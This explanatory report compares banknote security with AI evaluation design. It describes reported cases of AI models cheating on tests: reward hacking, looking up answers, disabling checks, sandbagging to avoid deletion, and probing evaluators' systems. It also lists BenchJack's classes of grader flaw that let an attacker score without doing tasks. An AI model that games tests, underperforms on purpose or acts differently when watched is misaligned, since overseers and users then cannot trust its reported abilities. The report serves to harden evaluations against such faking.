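# Designing AI evaluations that stay hard to fake: lessons from banknote security

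## What it means to fake a banknote or an AI evaluation

Banknote security is the work of making paper money that ordinary people can recognise and criminals cannot easily imitate. AI evaluation is the testing of AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, to find out what they can do and how they tend to behave. A shopkeeper accepts a note because it carries the right marks, and a company or government accepts a model partly because it produced the right test results. Neither has time to check on the spot whether the note is genuine or the model has the abilities and tendencies its results suggest, and people can profit by faking the marks or the results. Central banks have far more practice with this problem than AI evaluators do, which is why this report compares the two fields.

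### What a check on a banknote has to do

A banknote is nearly worthless as an object. People accept it because they trust the central bank and expect others to accept it too. Banco de España's *Security features on banknotes* says that notes need features that are hard to counterfeit because people would stop trusting cash if fakes circulated.

The check therefore has to suit a stranger in a hurry. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (de Heij, 2010), from the Dutch central bank, estimates that a retailer takes in around 120 notes a day and needs a check that lasts less than two seconds and does not start a discussion with the customer. At half a minute per note, the retailer would spend an hour a day on inspection. Members of the public receive one or two notes a day and mostly do not want to check them at all; de Heij allows six seconds for the times when they do.

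Most counterfeiters no longer try to repeat the process that makes a genuine note. As the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) explains, they simulate the result with much cheaper equipment, and their copy only has to pass the checks that people actually make. When the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the dollar, interviewed 1,423 people about its 1996 notes, colour was the first thing they checked, and common computer equipment copies colour easily. A security feature doesn't protect a shop if nobody looks at it, and *Currency Design in the United States and Abroad* (Anderson and Williams, 2007) cites studies suggesting that many people are not aware of even one such feature on their country's notes.

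A modern banknote carries checks for several kinds of user. Anyone can make a public check unaided, for instance by holding the note up to the light to see the watermark. Currency News, a trade publication, calls such features "level-1". A professional check (level 2) needs a tool, a machine or training. An issuer-only check (level 3) is secret, and only the central bank can make it.

Central banks judge their success against counterfeiting by counting fakes. They distinguish passed counterfeits, which somebody accepted before anyone noticed, from seized counterfeits, which police confiscated before they circulated. The usual measure is the number of counterfeits found in circulation, typically over a year, per million genuine notes (parts per million, or ppm). The National Research Council gave rates from the mid-2000s of about 5 ppm for the US dollar, 65 for the euro and 1,000 for the Canadian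 dollar. Even a low counterfeiting rate can lead merchants to refuse genuine notes. When fake Canadian $100 notes reached 300 ppm, as many as 11 percent of merchants stopped accepting $100 notes.

### What an AI evaluation is and who relies on it

An AI evaluation gives a model tasks and scores what it does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines the basic terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a rule for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators run several trials because a model's output varies between runs. A grader, which can be a program, another model with a marking scheme, or a person, scores the output. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators compare models.

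How easily a model can fake an evaluation depends a lot on what the grader checks. A model acting as a travel agent can finish with the message "Your flight has been booked" whether or not it has booked anything, so a careful grader ignores the message and searches the database for the reservation.

Developers use evaluations to decide which version of a model to keep, and customers use them to choose between models. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that tie a model's release and safeguards to risk thresholds, and that they rely on evaluations to inform those thresholds. Governments use the same kind of evidence to make policy. Few of these people run the tests themselves. Like the shopkeeper, they have to decide based on a sign that can mislead them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety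 Report 2026*, warn of an "evaluation gap", because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use.

Evaluations measure capabilities and propensities. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding a security flaw in software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as telling users what they want to hear instead of an unwelcome truth. Measuring one reveals little about the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it.

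*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference mathematically. It models capabilities with a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of success at a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For propensities, the paper multiplies two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when the propensity lies between the two limits.

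One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the 1 percent chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10. Both can expect less than the $15 they could have had on average, even if they can do the arithmetic.

A capability evaluation fails if it doesn't elicit the model's best performance, and a propensity evaluation fails if the model doesn't behave during the test as it usually does.

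### Three ways to fake an evaluation

Faking an evaluation means getting the result a test rewards without having the property the test is meant to measure, whether or not there is any intent to deceive. NIST, the US standards body, treats a model as having cheated when its solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood, or should have understood, about the rules. This is sensible for anyone who has to use the score, because a fake can cause harm without intent, just as a shop loses money on photocopied banknotes even though the copier has no intentions.

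One way to fake a test is to score well without the ability it measures, as a pupil might after seeing the exam paper beforehand. AI models can do this through contamination, when test questions or answers reach them through training data or the web. Evaluators respond with held-out tests, whose content they keep from developers and models. A model can also score well by reward hacking, which means exploiting the grader or the test environment instead of doing the task. NIST lists several cases. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to repair bugs in real software projects, some models searched the project's stored history and found information about its future state. The testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15 percent.

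A model can also hide an ability by deliberately scoring below it, which is called sandbagging. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". Evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether it tried. In a 2025 case that O'Brien describes, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model some chemistry questions and left a note for it to find, saying that a high score would lead to deletion. o3 worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. If evaluators miss a dangerous ability, the model will probably be released with safeguards that are too weak.

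A misleadingly low score can also come from a faulty test rather than sandbagging, much as a cashier can turn away a genuine note. For example, Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did.

The remaining way to fake an evaluation is to behave well only when tested, like a driver who slows down for a speed camera and speeds up after it. This requires evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which current models already have to some degree. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) names the resulting gap, which is the difference in some behaviour between a task the model recognises as a test and the same task in ordinary use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the pattern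 as an observer effect and calls it "evaluation faking". That term is narrower than "faking" as used here, because it leaves out leaked answers. Behaving well only when tested affects propensity evaluations most, because good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

### Where the pressure to fake comes from

People counterfeit notes mainly for money. The motive is harder to identify with AI models, and it is more useful to talk about optimization pressure, meaning repeated selection or training that favours whatever scores well. This pressure has three sources.

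First, a developer's choices can raise a score without making the model better. Anthropic recommends evaluations partly because they give researchers metrics to "optimize against", and it advises teams to begin with tasks that their systems mostly fail, so that there is room to improve. This is ordinary good engineering. But a developer who builds twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score has selected for anything that raises the score, including luck and leaked answers. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40 percent to above 80 percent in a year, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone how much of that rise came from better programming.

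In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the adjustment depends on the score and not on what the developer intended, training reinforces exploiting a high-scoring loophole just as it would reinforce an honest solution. The model can then carry the habit of reward hacking into an evaluation that was not used in training.

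A model's reasoning during a test can also push it toward faking the result. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can often read it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described models that reason about "what the grader wants" and search the test computer for files with names like "grader.py".

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined sometimes tried to break or get around those rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's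 Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts and are probably too low, since AISI's automated monitor may miss some. Staff also read the transcripts by hand, and as far as AISI knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

In some runs, the model's written reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model took the action anyway. Often the reasoning did not mention cheating at all. So it is not always clear whether an attempt came from a strategy worked out during the run or from a habit learned in training, and evaluators should probably plan for both.

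### How far the comparison goes

The parts of the two systems line up roughly as follows.

| Banknotes | AI evaluation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Note | Model | The thing that people must judge |
| Counterfeiter | Optimizer: the developer, the training process or the model itself | The source of pressure to pass without the real property |
| Security feature | Test item | What the check looks at |
| Cash handler | User of the model or of its test results | The person who relies on the check |
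| Central bank | Evaluator | The designer of the check |

The model appears in two rows, because it can be both the thing under inspection and one of the forces working to get it through. The main differences are these:

- A note cannot know that someone is inspecting it, whereas a model may recognise a test and act differently because of it.
- The central bank makes the genuine article and can lay a suspect note beside it, whereas an evaluator has no certified genuine model to compare with.
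- Effort spent on passing a test can produce the real ability, as when a model that trains on programming tasks learns to program, whereas a better counterfeit is never genuine.

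## Working out who would fake the test, and trying it first

Central banks start designing a banknote by listing its likely counterfeiters. A teenager with a home printer and a government with a banknote press have different tools, make different quantities and get rid of their notes in different ways, so a feature that stops one may not stop the other. Once they have this list, the bank's own staff try to make the fakes themselves. AI evaluators can also list who might try to fake a test, then try to fake it themselves.

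### Five classes of counterfeiter

The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) sorts counterfeiters into five classes by their tools and methods. The Council kept the scheme in its 2007 report but renamed the "hobbyist" class "opportunist".

| Class | Tools | Output | How they pass notes | Features that deter them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Handwork, such as pasting new numbers on a $10 note to make it a $100 | Very small | In person | Fine lines, microprinting, security strip |
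| Opportunist | Home or office scanner and ink-jet printer, craft supplies | A few notes, as needed | In person or through friends | Paper, watermark, special inks, fine lines, security strip |
| Petty criminal | The same, plus specialist paper and inks | Small to moderate, often over years | In person or through associates | Special inks, fine lines, microprinting |
| Professional criminal | Offset presses (the ordinary commercial kind), controlled materials | Large, with a stockpile | Through criminal networks | Machine-readable features |
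| State-sponsored | The issuing government's own processes, including intaglio (engraved-plate) presses | Large | Through legal and illegal networks, often by people who don't know | Machine-readable features |

The number of classes is a matter of convenience, and Reid, in *The Counterfeiter Classification*, manages with four. What matters more is how unevenly the features work. The Council gave the watermark a high deterrent value against hobbyists and a low one against professionals. These grades came from reasoning about each class's equipment, without experiments, and the Council called them highly qualitative. By 2007 it was more pessimistic, and judged that the features then on US notes did not significantly deter professionals or states at all. (The "superdollar", a state-sponsored fake, copied nearly all of them.)

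Police work is more effective against these two classes because they print in bulk, store the notes and rely on many people, which gives the US Secret Service, the agency that investigates counterfeiting, something to trace. Opportunists leave much less of a trail. The Council described them as printing a few notes on demand and spending them in shops, and put their median age at perhaps 18. Secret Service figures for fiscal 2005, in millions of dollars, show the difference.

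| Printing method | Main class | Passed in US | Seized in US | Passed abroad | Seized abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-jet | Opportunist, petty criminal | 29.2 | 5.9 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Copier or laser printer | Opportunist, petty criminal | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Offset press in the US | Professional | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.07 | 7.2 |
| Offset press abroad | Professional | 21.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
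| Intaglio press abroad | State-sponsored | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 56.2 | 14.7 | 4.8 | 20.3 |

In the US, counterfeiters passed about five dollars of ink-jet fakes for every dollar police seized. Abroad, where large operations kept stockpiles, seizures exceeded passed notes by four to one.

Digital equipment caused this shift. Fewer than 20 percent of the counterfeiting operations that the authorities shut down in 1995 used it, compared with 93 percent in fiscal 2001. It produced a smaller share of the fake money, 54 percent of the value found in the US in 2005, presumably because each digital operation was small.

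The Council predicted this in *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). At the time, lithographic presses, mostly run by professionals, still produced 90 percent of fakes, and copiers and printers accounted for only a few million dollars a year. The Council nevertheless named the casual counterfeiter as the greatest threat, because good colour printers were about to become cheap and a few notes each from thousands of people would be almost impossible to track. An evaluator drawing up a similar list should ask who will soon be able to fake a test, as well as who is faking it now.

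### Where a feature can act

A counterfeit note does no harm until somebody accepts it. The National Research Council therefore modelled counterfeiting as a flow of fake money through production, a stockpile, an attempt to pass it, and circulation, with removal possible along the way. A defence can act at any of these points:

- Production: many colour copiers and image programs recognise major currencies and refuse to reproduce them. Features that are hard to simulate also raise the effort of making a note.
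- Stockpile: police can seize the notes before anyone spends them.
- Passing: a cashier can reject a note if it has a feature that is visible, usable and familiar. Machines help too, and manufacturers told the Council that even simple ones caught 90 percent of US-made fakes in controlled trials.
- Removal: banks' sorting machines take out fakes that reach them. Members of the public have little reason to help, since anyone who hands in a fake loses its value and may have to answer questions.

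Five quantities determine how much fake money circulates in the long run. Call the production rate ρ, the rate of seizure from stockpiles c, and the share of passing attempts that succeed s. Holders of circulating fakes try to pass them on at a rate θ, and banks remove them at a rate β. New fakes enter circulation at the rate s(ρ − c). If y is the amount circulating, fakes leave at the rate (β + θ(1 − s))y, since every failed attempt takes a note out of use. Setting the two equal gives

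y = s(ρ − c) / (β + θ(1 − s)).

The Council showed why this matters with a made-up example. Feature A is easy to imitate but also easy to check, so it deters only 10 percent of production but 90 percent of passing attempts (ρ = 0.9, s = 0.1). Feature B is hard to imitate and hard to check, with the percentages reversed. With θ at 50 and β at 10, and with seizures in proportion to production, A leaves less than a third as much fake money in circulation as B, even though ρ and s have the same sum for both. A does better because each handover is another good chance to catch the fake. The numerator is the same for both features, but the denominator is 10 + 50 × 0.9 = 55 for A and 10 + 50 × 0.1 = 15 for B.

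The Council warned against using this model to make policy. Nobody had measured most of its quantities, including the share of attempts to pass a counterfeit that succeed. A useful model would also have to consider whole sets of features, because features interact, and be validated against field data or experiments.

With that warning in mind, under the model, false scores are probably harder to filter out than counterfeit banknotes, because people who repeat a score in rankings, sales material and policy papers seldom check it. This puts s close to 1 and reduces the formula to roughly (ρ − c)/β. The number of false scores in use then depends on how many are produced, how many are stopped before publication, and how quickly the rest are withdrawn. That is a reason to put most of the effort in before the test is issued.

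### How central banks attack their own notes

Central banks call this effort adversarial analysis. In *Countering Counterfeiting*, Reid describes how an analyst plays the counterfeiter and makes simulated fakes in a laboratory, guided by forensic study of the materials and techniques used in real counterfeits.

The French central bank has a permanent team that makes counterfeits to find new techniques before criminals do. According to Banque de France's *Counterfeit Research Center (CRC)* (2023), its "in house counterfeiters" produce fakes at amateur, semi-professional and professional levels, and they identify new techniques six months to two years early. Working at several levels matters because a feature that an expert with a press can't reproduce in a week may still fail against a simple trick that thousands of people can copy.

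Other banks share a laboratory. Central Banking's *To play the counterfeiter* describes the Reproduction Research Centre in Copenhagen, which eight central banks set up in response to the colour copiers and scanners of the 1980s. Its three full-time technicians test whether commercially available equipment and materials can imitate a security feature. The Bank of England tested the polymer and all the features of its first polymer notes there before it gave the design final approval. Victoria Cleland, then the Bank's chief cashier, said such work should establish how long a copy takes to make, what it costs, what equipment it needs and how authentic it looks. Companies that sell security features may hear the results from their customers but usually take no part in the tests.

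This is cheap by the standards of currency research. In 2012 the US Federal Reserve spent $41,000 on the centre, 1 percent of its budget for research on deterring counterfeits.

Comparing the results of different attacks is harder. The central banks of the US, Canada, Australia, England and Mexico found that each judged its fakes by its own criteria, and from 2015 they worked out a common method. Surrency, Lamothe and colleagues explain in *'Four Nations' Common Adversarial Analysis Assessment Methodology* that the method scores the quality of a fake separately from the difficulty of making it. Quality has six levels, from very poor to excellent, based on how closely the general public, trained users and experts would each have to look to detect the fake. Difficulty is broken down into skill, start-up effort, continuing effort, cost and time.

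It is reassuring if a month of expert work produces only a poor fake, but the feature has failed if someone can make an excellent one in an afternoon. Surrency and colleagues caution that the result applies only to the specific feature, design and method of attack tested. AI evaluators would do well to adopt the same limit.

### Who would fake an AI evaluation

The same sorting by means and motive gives four sources of false results in AI evaluation, ranging from no intent to something like a plan.

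- Accidental contamination needs no motive. Evaluators can even cause it themselves, for instance by leaving a solution in a settings file that the model can open.
- A developer who tunes to the test has a commercial motive and plenty of means, such as choosing training data that resembles the test. It need not break any rule to do so.
- A trained model may exploit the grader out of a habit learned in training. Its means are the tools the evaluator gives it, which often include the ability to write and run programs.
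- A model may also reason its way around the test as it runs, as one of Anthropic's models did with BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark.

AISI met a case of the last kind when it accidentally set up an unsolvable cybersecurity test. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

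These sources differ from classes of counterfeiter in two respects. First, several can apply to the same model, which may have seen some of the answers, learned some bad habits and worked out some shortcuts during the run. Second, policing holds back the strongest counterfeiters when banknote features don't, but evaluators have no equivalent of the Secret Service, so the test itself and the people who review its results have to deal with the strongest models.

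### How often models cheat

The best public counts of successful cheating come from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which searched its past test records in 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the answer online, and one in which the earlier o3 did. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the problem, in one case by disabling the failing check.

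These rates are around 1 percent or less of the SWE-bench tasks. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks but that attempts were much more common. Every model it examined on Cybench tried to guess at least one answer without solving the puzzle, and none guessed right. The rate also depended heavily on the test. On CVE-Bench, where a model must break into a server through one specified flaw, several of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found.

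All those models date from 2025 or earlier, and later figures are more worrying. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, covered much longer tasks in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). It found cheating in at least 16 percent of the apparently successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more.

In June 2026, cheating undermined METR's attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Some submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

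The estimate depended on how METR counted those runs. Counting them as failures, its normal practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It had to rely on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

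Telling a model not to cheat does not work well. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the results of a 2025 METR experiment in which the model reward hacked 80 percent of the time, both with the original prompt and after "Please do not cheat" was added. Other wordings gave rates between 70 and 95 percent, and the highest followed a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Asking models afterwards does not work well either, since AISI found that they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time.

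The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. According to NIST's *Background*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that any pass had to be a cheat. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thought that the details of training mattered more. It did 475 runs per model, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The two groups used different models and tasks, so both could be right. A constant rate would still be a problem if stronger models cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

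### An automated counterfeiter for benchmarks

Evaluators can use adversarial analysis to look for things models could do beyond the behavior recorded in counts like these. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, have automated this analysis for AI. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, they present BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs) to attack a benchmark.

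BenchJack first maps the benchmark's code, including the places where the model's output reaches the grader. It then searches for known kinds of flaw, with help from ordinary security-scanning tools. Finally, it builds an attack and improves it until it gets the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The attack has to run through the benchmark's official starting point, and may use only information a tested model could see and actions it could take. The benchmark may not be changed beforehand.

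Wang and colleagues derived their list of flaws from earlier incidents. It has eight classes:

- The model and the grader share an environment, so the model can alter what the grader relies on.
- The answers are within the model's reach, in the test files or online.
- The grader runs the model's output as program code.
- The model's answer can contain instructions that sway another model acting as judge.
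- The grader accepts an answer because it contains the right words somewhere.
- The grader checks something easier than the task, or skips a check.
- The grader trusts a result, such as a test log, that the model could have written.
- The model has powers that the task does not require, such as full control of its machine.

The team ran BenchJack on ten widely used benchmarks, which contain more than 8,000 tasks in programming, web browsing, office computing and other work. It found 219 separate flaws. On nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, its attacks reached near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one attack to fit them all, though BenchJack still passed every task in one part of it.

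Most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and those that affected the whole benchmark caused nearly all the damage. Their most common causes were a shared environment and trust in results that the model could write. A benchmark can therefore have hundreds of carefully checked questions and still offer no protection against an attacker, just as excellent engraving doesn't protect a banknote if the shop's machine reads only one magnetic mark.

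Repairs worked only for some designs. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent fix each benchmark, which stopped almost all the original attacks. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained easy to fake. The four that improved kept the model separate from the grader or had other sound features, such as strict rules for reading the model's output. The team repeated the cycle of attack and repair on these four, and within three rounds the share of tasks that BenchJack could fake fell below 10 percent. It fell to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which test desktop and web tasks.

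That zero should be read like a central bank's laboratory result. It means that one attacker, built on one coding agent, could find no further attacks. The AI evaluator is in a weaker position than the Banque de France, which claims a lead over real counterfeiters, because attacking a test with this year's best public model gives no lead over next year's. But running the attack again costs far less than a fortnight in Copenhagen.

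### Are these only bugs?

A benchmark's maintainers could fairly object that BenchJack found the kind of programming mistakes all software has, and that a possible attack does not make any published score false. BenchJack could study the benchmark's code in advance with the sole aim of cheating, whereas a model under test normally tries to do the task it is given. CAISI's low counts support the objection, as does AISI's practice of reading transcripts by hand before it publishes a result.

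The objection is right about individual past scores. Whether a score is false depends on what the model did in those runs, and only the records can show that. Sometimes they do, as with IQuest-Coder-V1, an example Wang and colleagues cite. Its developer claimed 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the project's stored history. If it would otherwise have failed those tasks, its score would have been about 61 percent.

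The objection is weaker as a defence of the benchmarks themselves. Many of the flaws were design decisions, so small repairs did not hold. The reader of a score also usually has no access to the records. The test was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the developer, but if a program can pass it without doing any work, a buyer who sees a score of 95 percent has to trust the developer that the model didn't do the same.

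### What to do before issuing a test

For someone building an evaluation, this work reduces to four steps. Separation comes first because it is the hardest to add later.

1. Separate the grader from the agent. The grader should run on a different machine or in a sealed environment, on copies of the model's work, and the model should be unable to read the answers or change the scoring files. It should also have no more internet access than the task needs. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the rule for programming tests is no access at all, while hacking tests allow software installation and a short list of approved sites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions to state exactly which methods are forbidden. That may not stop a model from cheating, but it makes a violation easier to identify.

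2. Run an agent that does nothing. It returns an empty answer to every task, and Wang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a flaw in the grading. This takes minutes and catches graders that count a crash as a success or skip a check. Propensity tests need a different reading, because an agent that does nothing also does no harm and may get full marks. In that case the evaluator should add a measure of whether the model did the useful part of the task, or the test will reward inactivity.

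3. Run an automated attacker, repair what it finds, and run it again until it finds nothing new. It helps to copy the Banque de France and attack at several levels: an ordinary model with ordinary instructions, a model told to maximise its score by any means, and an attacker that has read the source code. For each successful attack, the evaluator should record how much of the test it faked and what it needed in skill, money and time, as the five central banks do. A new attack is due whenever a much stronger model appears. A few deliberately impossible tasks are also worth including, since any pass on them is certain to be fake.

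4. Read the transcripts of the highest-scoring runs from a trial with real models, because that is where successful cheating will be. Where there are too many to read, models can do the first pass. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving several reviewer models the transcript, the score, the intended solution and examples of what counts as cheating. Each reviewer states its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5, after people have confirmed the successful ones. It advises starting with reviewers that flag too much, since people can discard false alarms but cannot recover a cheat that nobody flagged. Some low-scoring runs deserve a look as well. When AISI went through 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, it found refusals and faulty tools, which can make a capable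 model look weak. If cheating remains after all this, the evaluator can do as METR did and publish the score under each way of counting it, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on that choice.

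## Making a fake cost more than the real thing

A successful laboratory attack shows that someone could fake a banknote or a test. Whether anyone will depends on what the fake costs, how often it passes and what it earns. Economists have worked out how these factors affect banknote counterfeiting and compared their results with police data. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI evaluations.

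### The break-even point

*The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) models two linked contests. In the first, counterfeiters choose how good to make their fakes, and the people who receive notes choose how carefully to check them. The second is among the recipients, because anyone who misses a fake may unknowingly pass it on.

The chance v that a recipient spots a fake rises with effort and falls with the quality q of the fake. Only the ratio of effort to quality matters, so if counterfeiters double the quality, recipients must double their effort to catch the same share. Let f(v) be the fraction of fakes that get into circulation, which falls as v rises. A counterfeiter who makes x notes of face value Δ, spends c(q) on making them and expects to lose ℓ through punishment earns

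profit = f(v)xΔ − c(q) − ℓ.

Anyone can take up counterfeiting. While there is a profit to make, more people join in, recipients meet more fakes and look harder, and f(v) falls until the profit is zero. At that point

f(v) = (c(q) + ℓ) / (xΔ).

Counterfeiters break even when the fraction of fakes that pass equals the average cost of a fake, including the expected punishment, divided by its face value. If a fake costs $4 in total, fake $20 notes break even when 20 percent of them pass, and fake $100 notes of the same quality break even when only 4 percent do. To make counterfeiting unprofitable, recipients and police would have to stop more than 80 percent of the fake twenties and more than 96 percent of the fake hundreds.

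### Why valuable notes attract better fakes

In practice, the quality of fakes rises with the denomination. Raising a fake's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth 20 cents on a $20 note and a dollar on a $100 note, so people who counterfeit hundreds spend more on paper, ink and printing.

Recipients also have more at stake with a $100 note. If they miss a fake and the next person catches it, they lose the full face value, so they have reason to look harder at larger notes. They also have reason to look harder when everyone else does, because the next person is then more likely to catch a fake they missed. The quality of fakes and the scrutiny they get therefore both rise with the value of the note. In the model, scrutiny rises faster, so recipients catch a larger share of high-value fakes, but the difference is much smaller than the $4 example suggests.

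US data fit this. Quercioli and Smith collected records of 8.5 million passed and 5.6 million seized notes from 1995 to 2004, mostly from the Secret Service, and added figures for later years. Counterfeiters would break even if their average cost per note equaled the face value multiplied by the share of fakes that passed.

| Note | Share of fakes that passed | Implied average cost of a fake |
|---|---|---|
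| $5 | 67% | $3.37 |
| $10 | 60% | $5.95 |
| $20 | 47% | $9.30 |
| $50 | 38% | $19.20 |
| $100 | 36% | $35.70 |

The value rises twentyfold from the $5 to the $100 note, but the share of counterfeits that passed falls by less than half. Quercioli and Smith inferred the costs from the model rather than from observed prices, although a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada told them the costs were realistic.

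Printing methods are more direct evidence of quality. In 1995, excluding fakes from Colombia, cheap digital equipment produced 14 percent of the passed $20 fakes and 12 percent of the $100 fakes. By 2004 it produced 98 percent of the fake twenties, which people check less closely, but only 55 percent of the fake hundreds.

Scrutiny is harder to observe, but the Federal Reserve Banks' records offer a clue. These banks receive worn and surplus notes from commercial banks and find the fakes that everyone before them missed. The share of all passed fakes that they find falls as the value rises from $1 to $50, as we would expect if people look harder at larger notes. This pattern does not hold at $100, perhaps because bank tellers miss the best fakes.

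### When faking became cheap

The ratio of seized to passed fakes in the US has fallen by about 90 percent since 1970. For $5, $10 and $20 notes, it fell by 80 percent between 1995 and 1998, as digital counterfeiting grew rapidly.

The simple break-even formula predicts the opposite. If new equipment cuts the cost of a fake $20 from $4 to $2 and nothing else changes, the share that passes should fall from 20 to 10 percent. Quercioli and Smith argue that digital equipment also made it cheaper to produce better fakes, so counterfeiters made better ones, and more of them passed even though recipients looked harder.

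This explanation has some weak points. With profits at zero, a higher pass rate means that counterfeiters spent more on each fake, which is surprising given that they were using ink-jet printers. The result also follows from the model only if the new technology cuts the cost of extra quality by a larger proportion than the total cost, whereas the paper describes digital printing as mainly cutting fixed costs. The National Research Council describes opportunists who print a few notes and spend them at once. This would explain the fall in seizures without any change in quality, since the police would have no stockpile to find. Both explanations could be partly right.

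Canada is a clearer example of fakes becoming more expensive to make. Between 1970 and 1976 it replaced its notes one by one with multicoloured designs. The rate of passed fakes then fell from its peak by 99 percent for the $5, $10 and $20 notes, 98 percent for the $50 and 93 percent for the $100. Colour printing was rare at the time, so the new notes cost far more to copy, and anyone could easily see the colours. The effect was temporary, and measuring from the peak year exaggerates it somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain falls this large in five notes with different launch dates.

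Economists disagree about whether cheaper checking always helps. In Quercioli and Smith's model, it reduces counterfeiting. Fung and Shao (2011) found in *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange* that costlier checking tends to reduce it, because sellers who can't afford to check enter the market only if enough buyers carry genuine money. This is of little use to an issuer, because it works by keeping sellers away. The equivalent in AI would be customers ignoring test scores altogether.

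### The price of a false score

Unlike a counterfeiter, an AI developer can build the real ability, so the evaluator needs to make faking cost more than building it. Suppose a fake costs F per attempt and passes with probability s, while building the ability costs R and passes with probability t. If developers can keep trying, a pass costs F/s on average by faking and about R/t by building the ability.

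Suppose, hypothetically, that the ability costs $1 million and passes 90 percent of the time, so an honest pass costs about $1.1 million. A fake costs $20,000 and passes 10 percent of the time, so a false pass costs $200,000. To remove the advantage of faking, the evaluator could make each fake cost more than $111,000, or catch more than 98 percent of fakes instead of 90 percent. The evaluator could also impose a penalty. If the developer lost a little over $100,000 for each fake caught, a false pass would cost about as much as an honest one.

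For many current benchmarks, F, the cost of faking a score, is tiny. Wang and colleagues showed this with an automated attacker that earned near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks it tried. The more that depends on a score, the more a developer can afford to spend on faking it. Like a $100 note, a test that decides whether a company may release its main product therefore needs closer scrutiny than a test whose results only researchers read.

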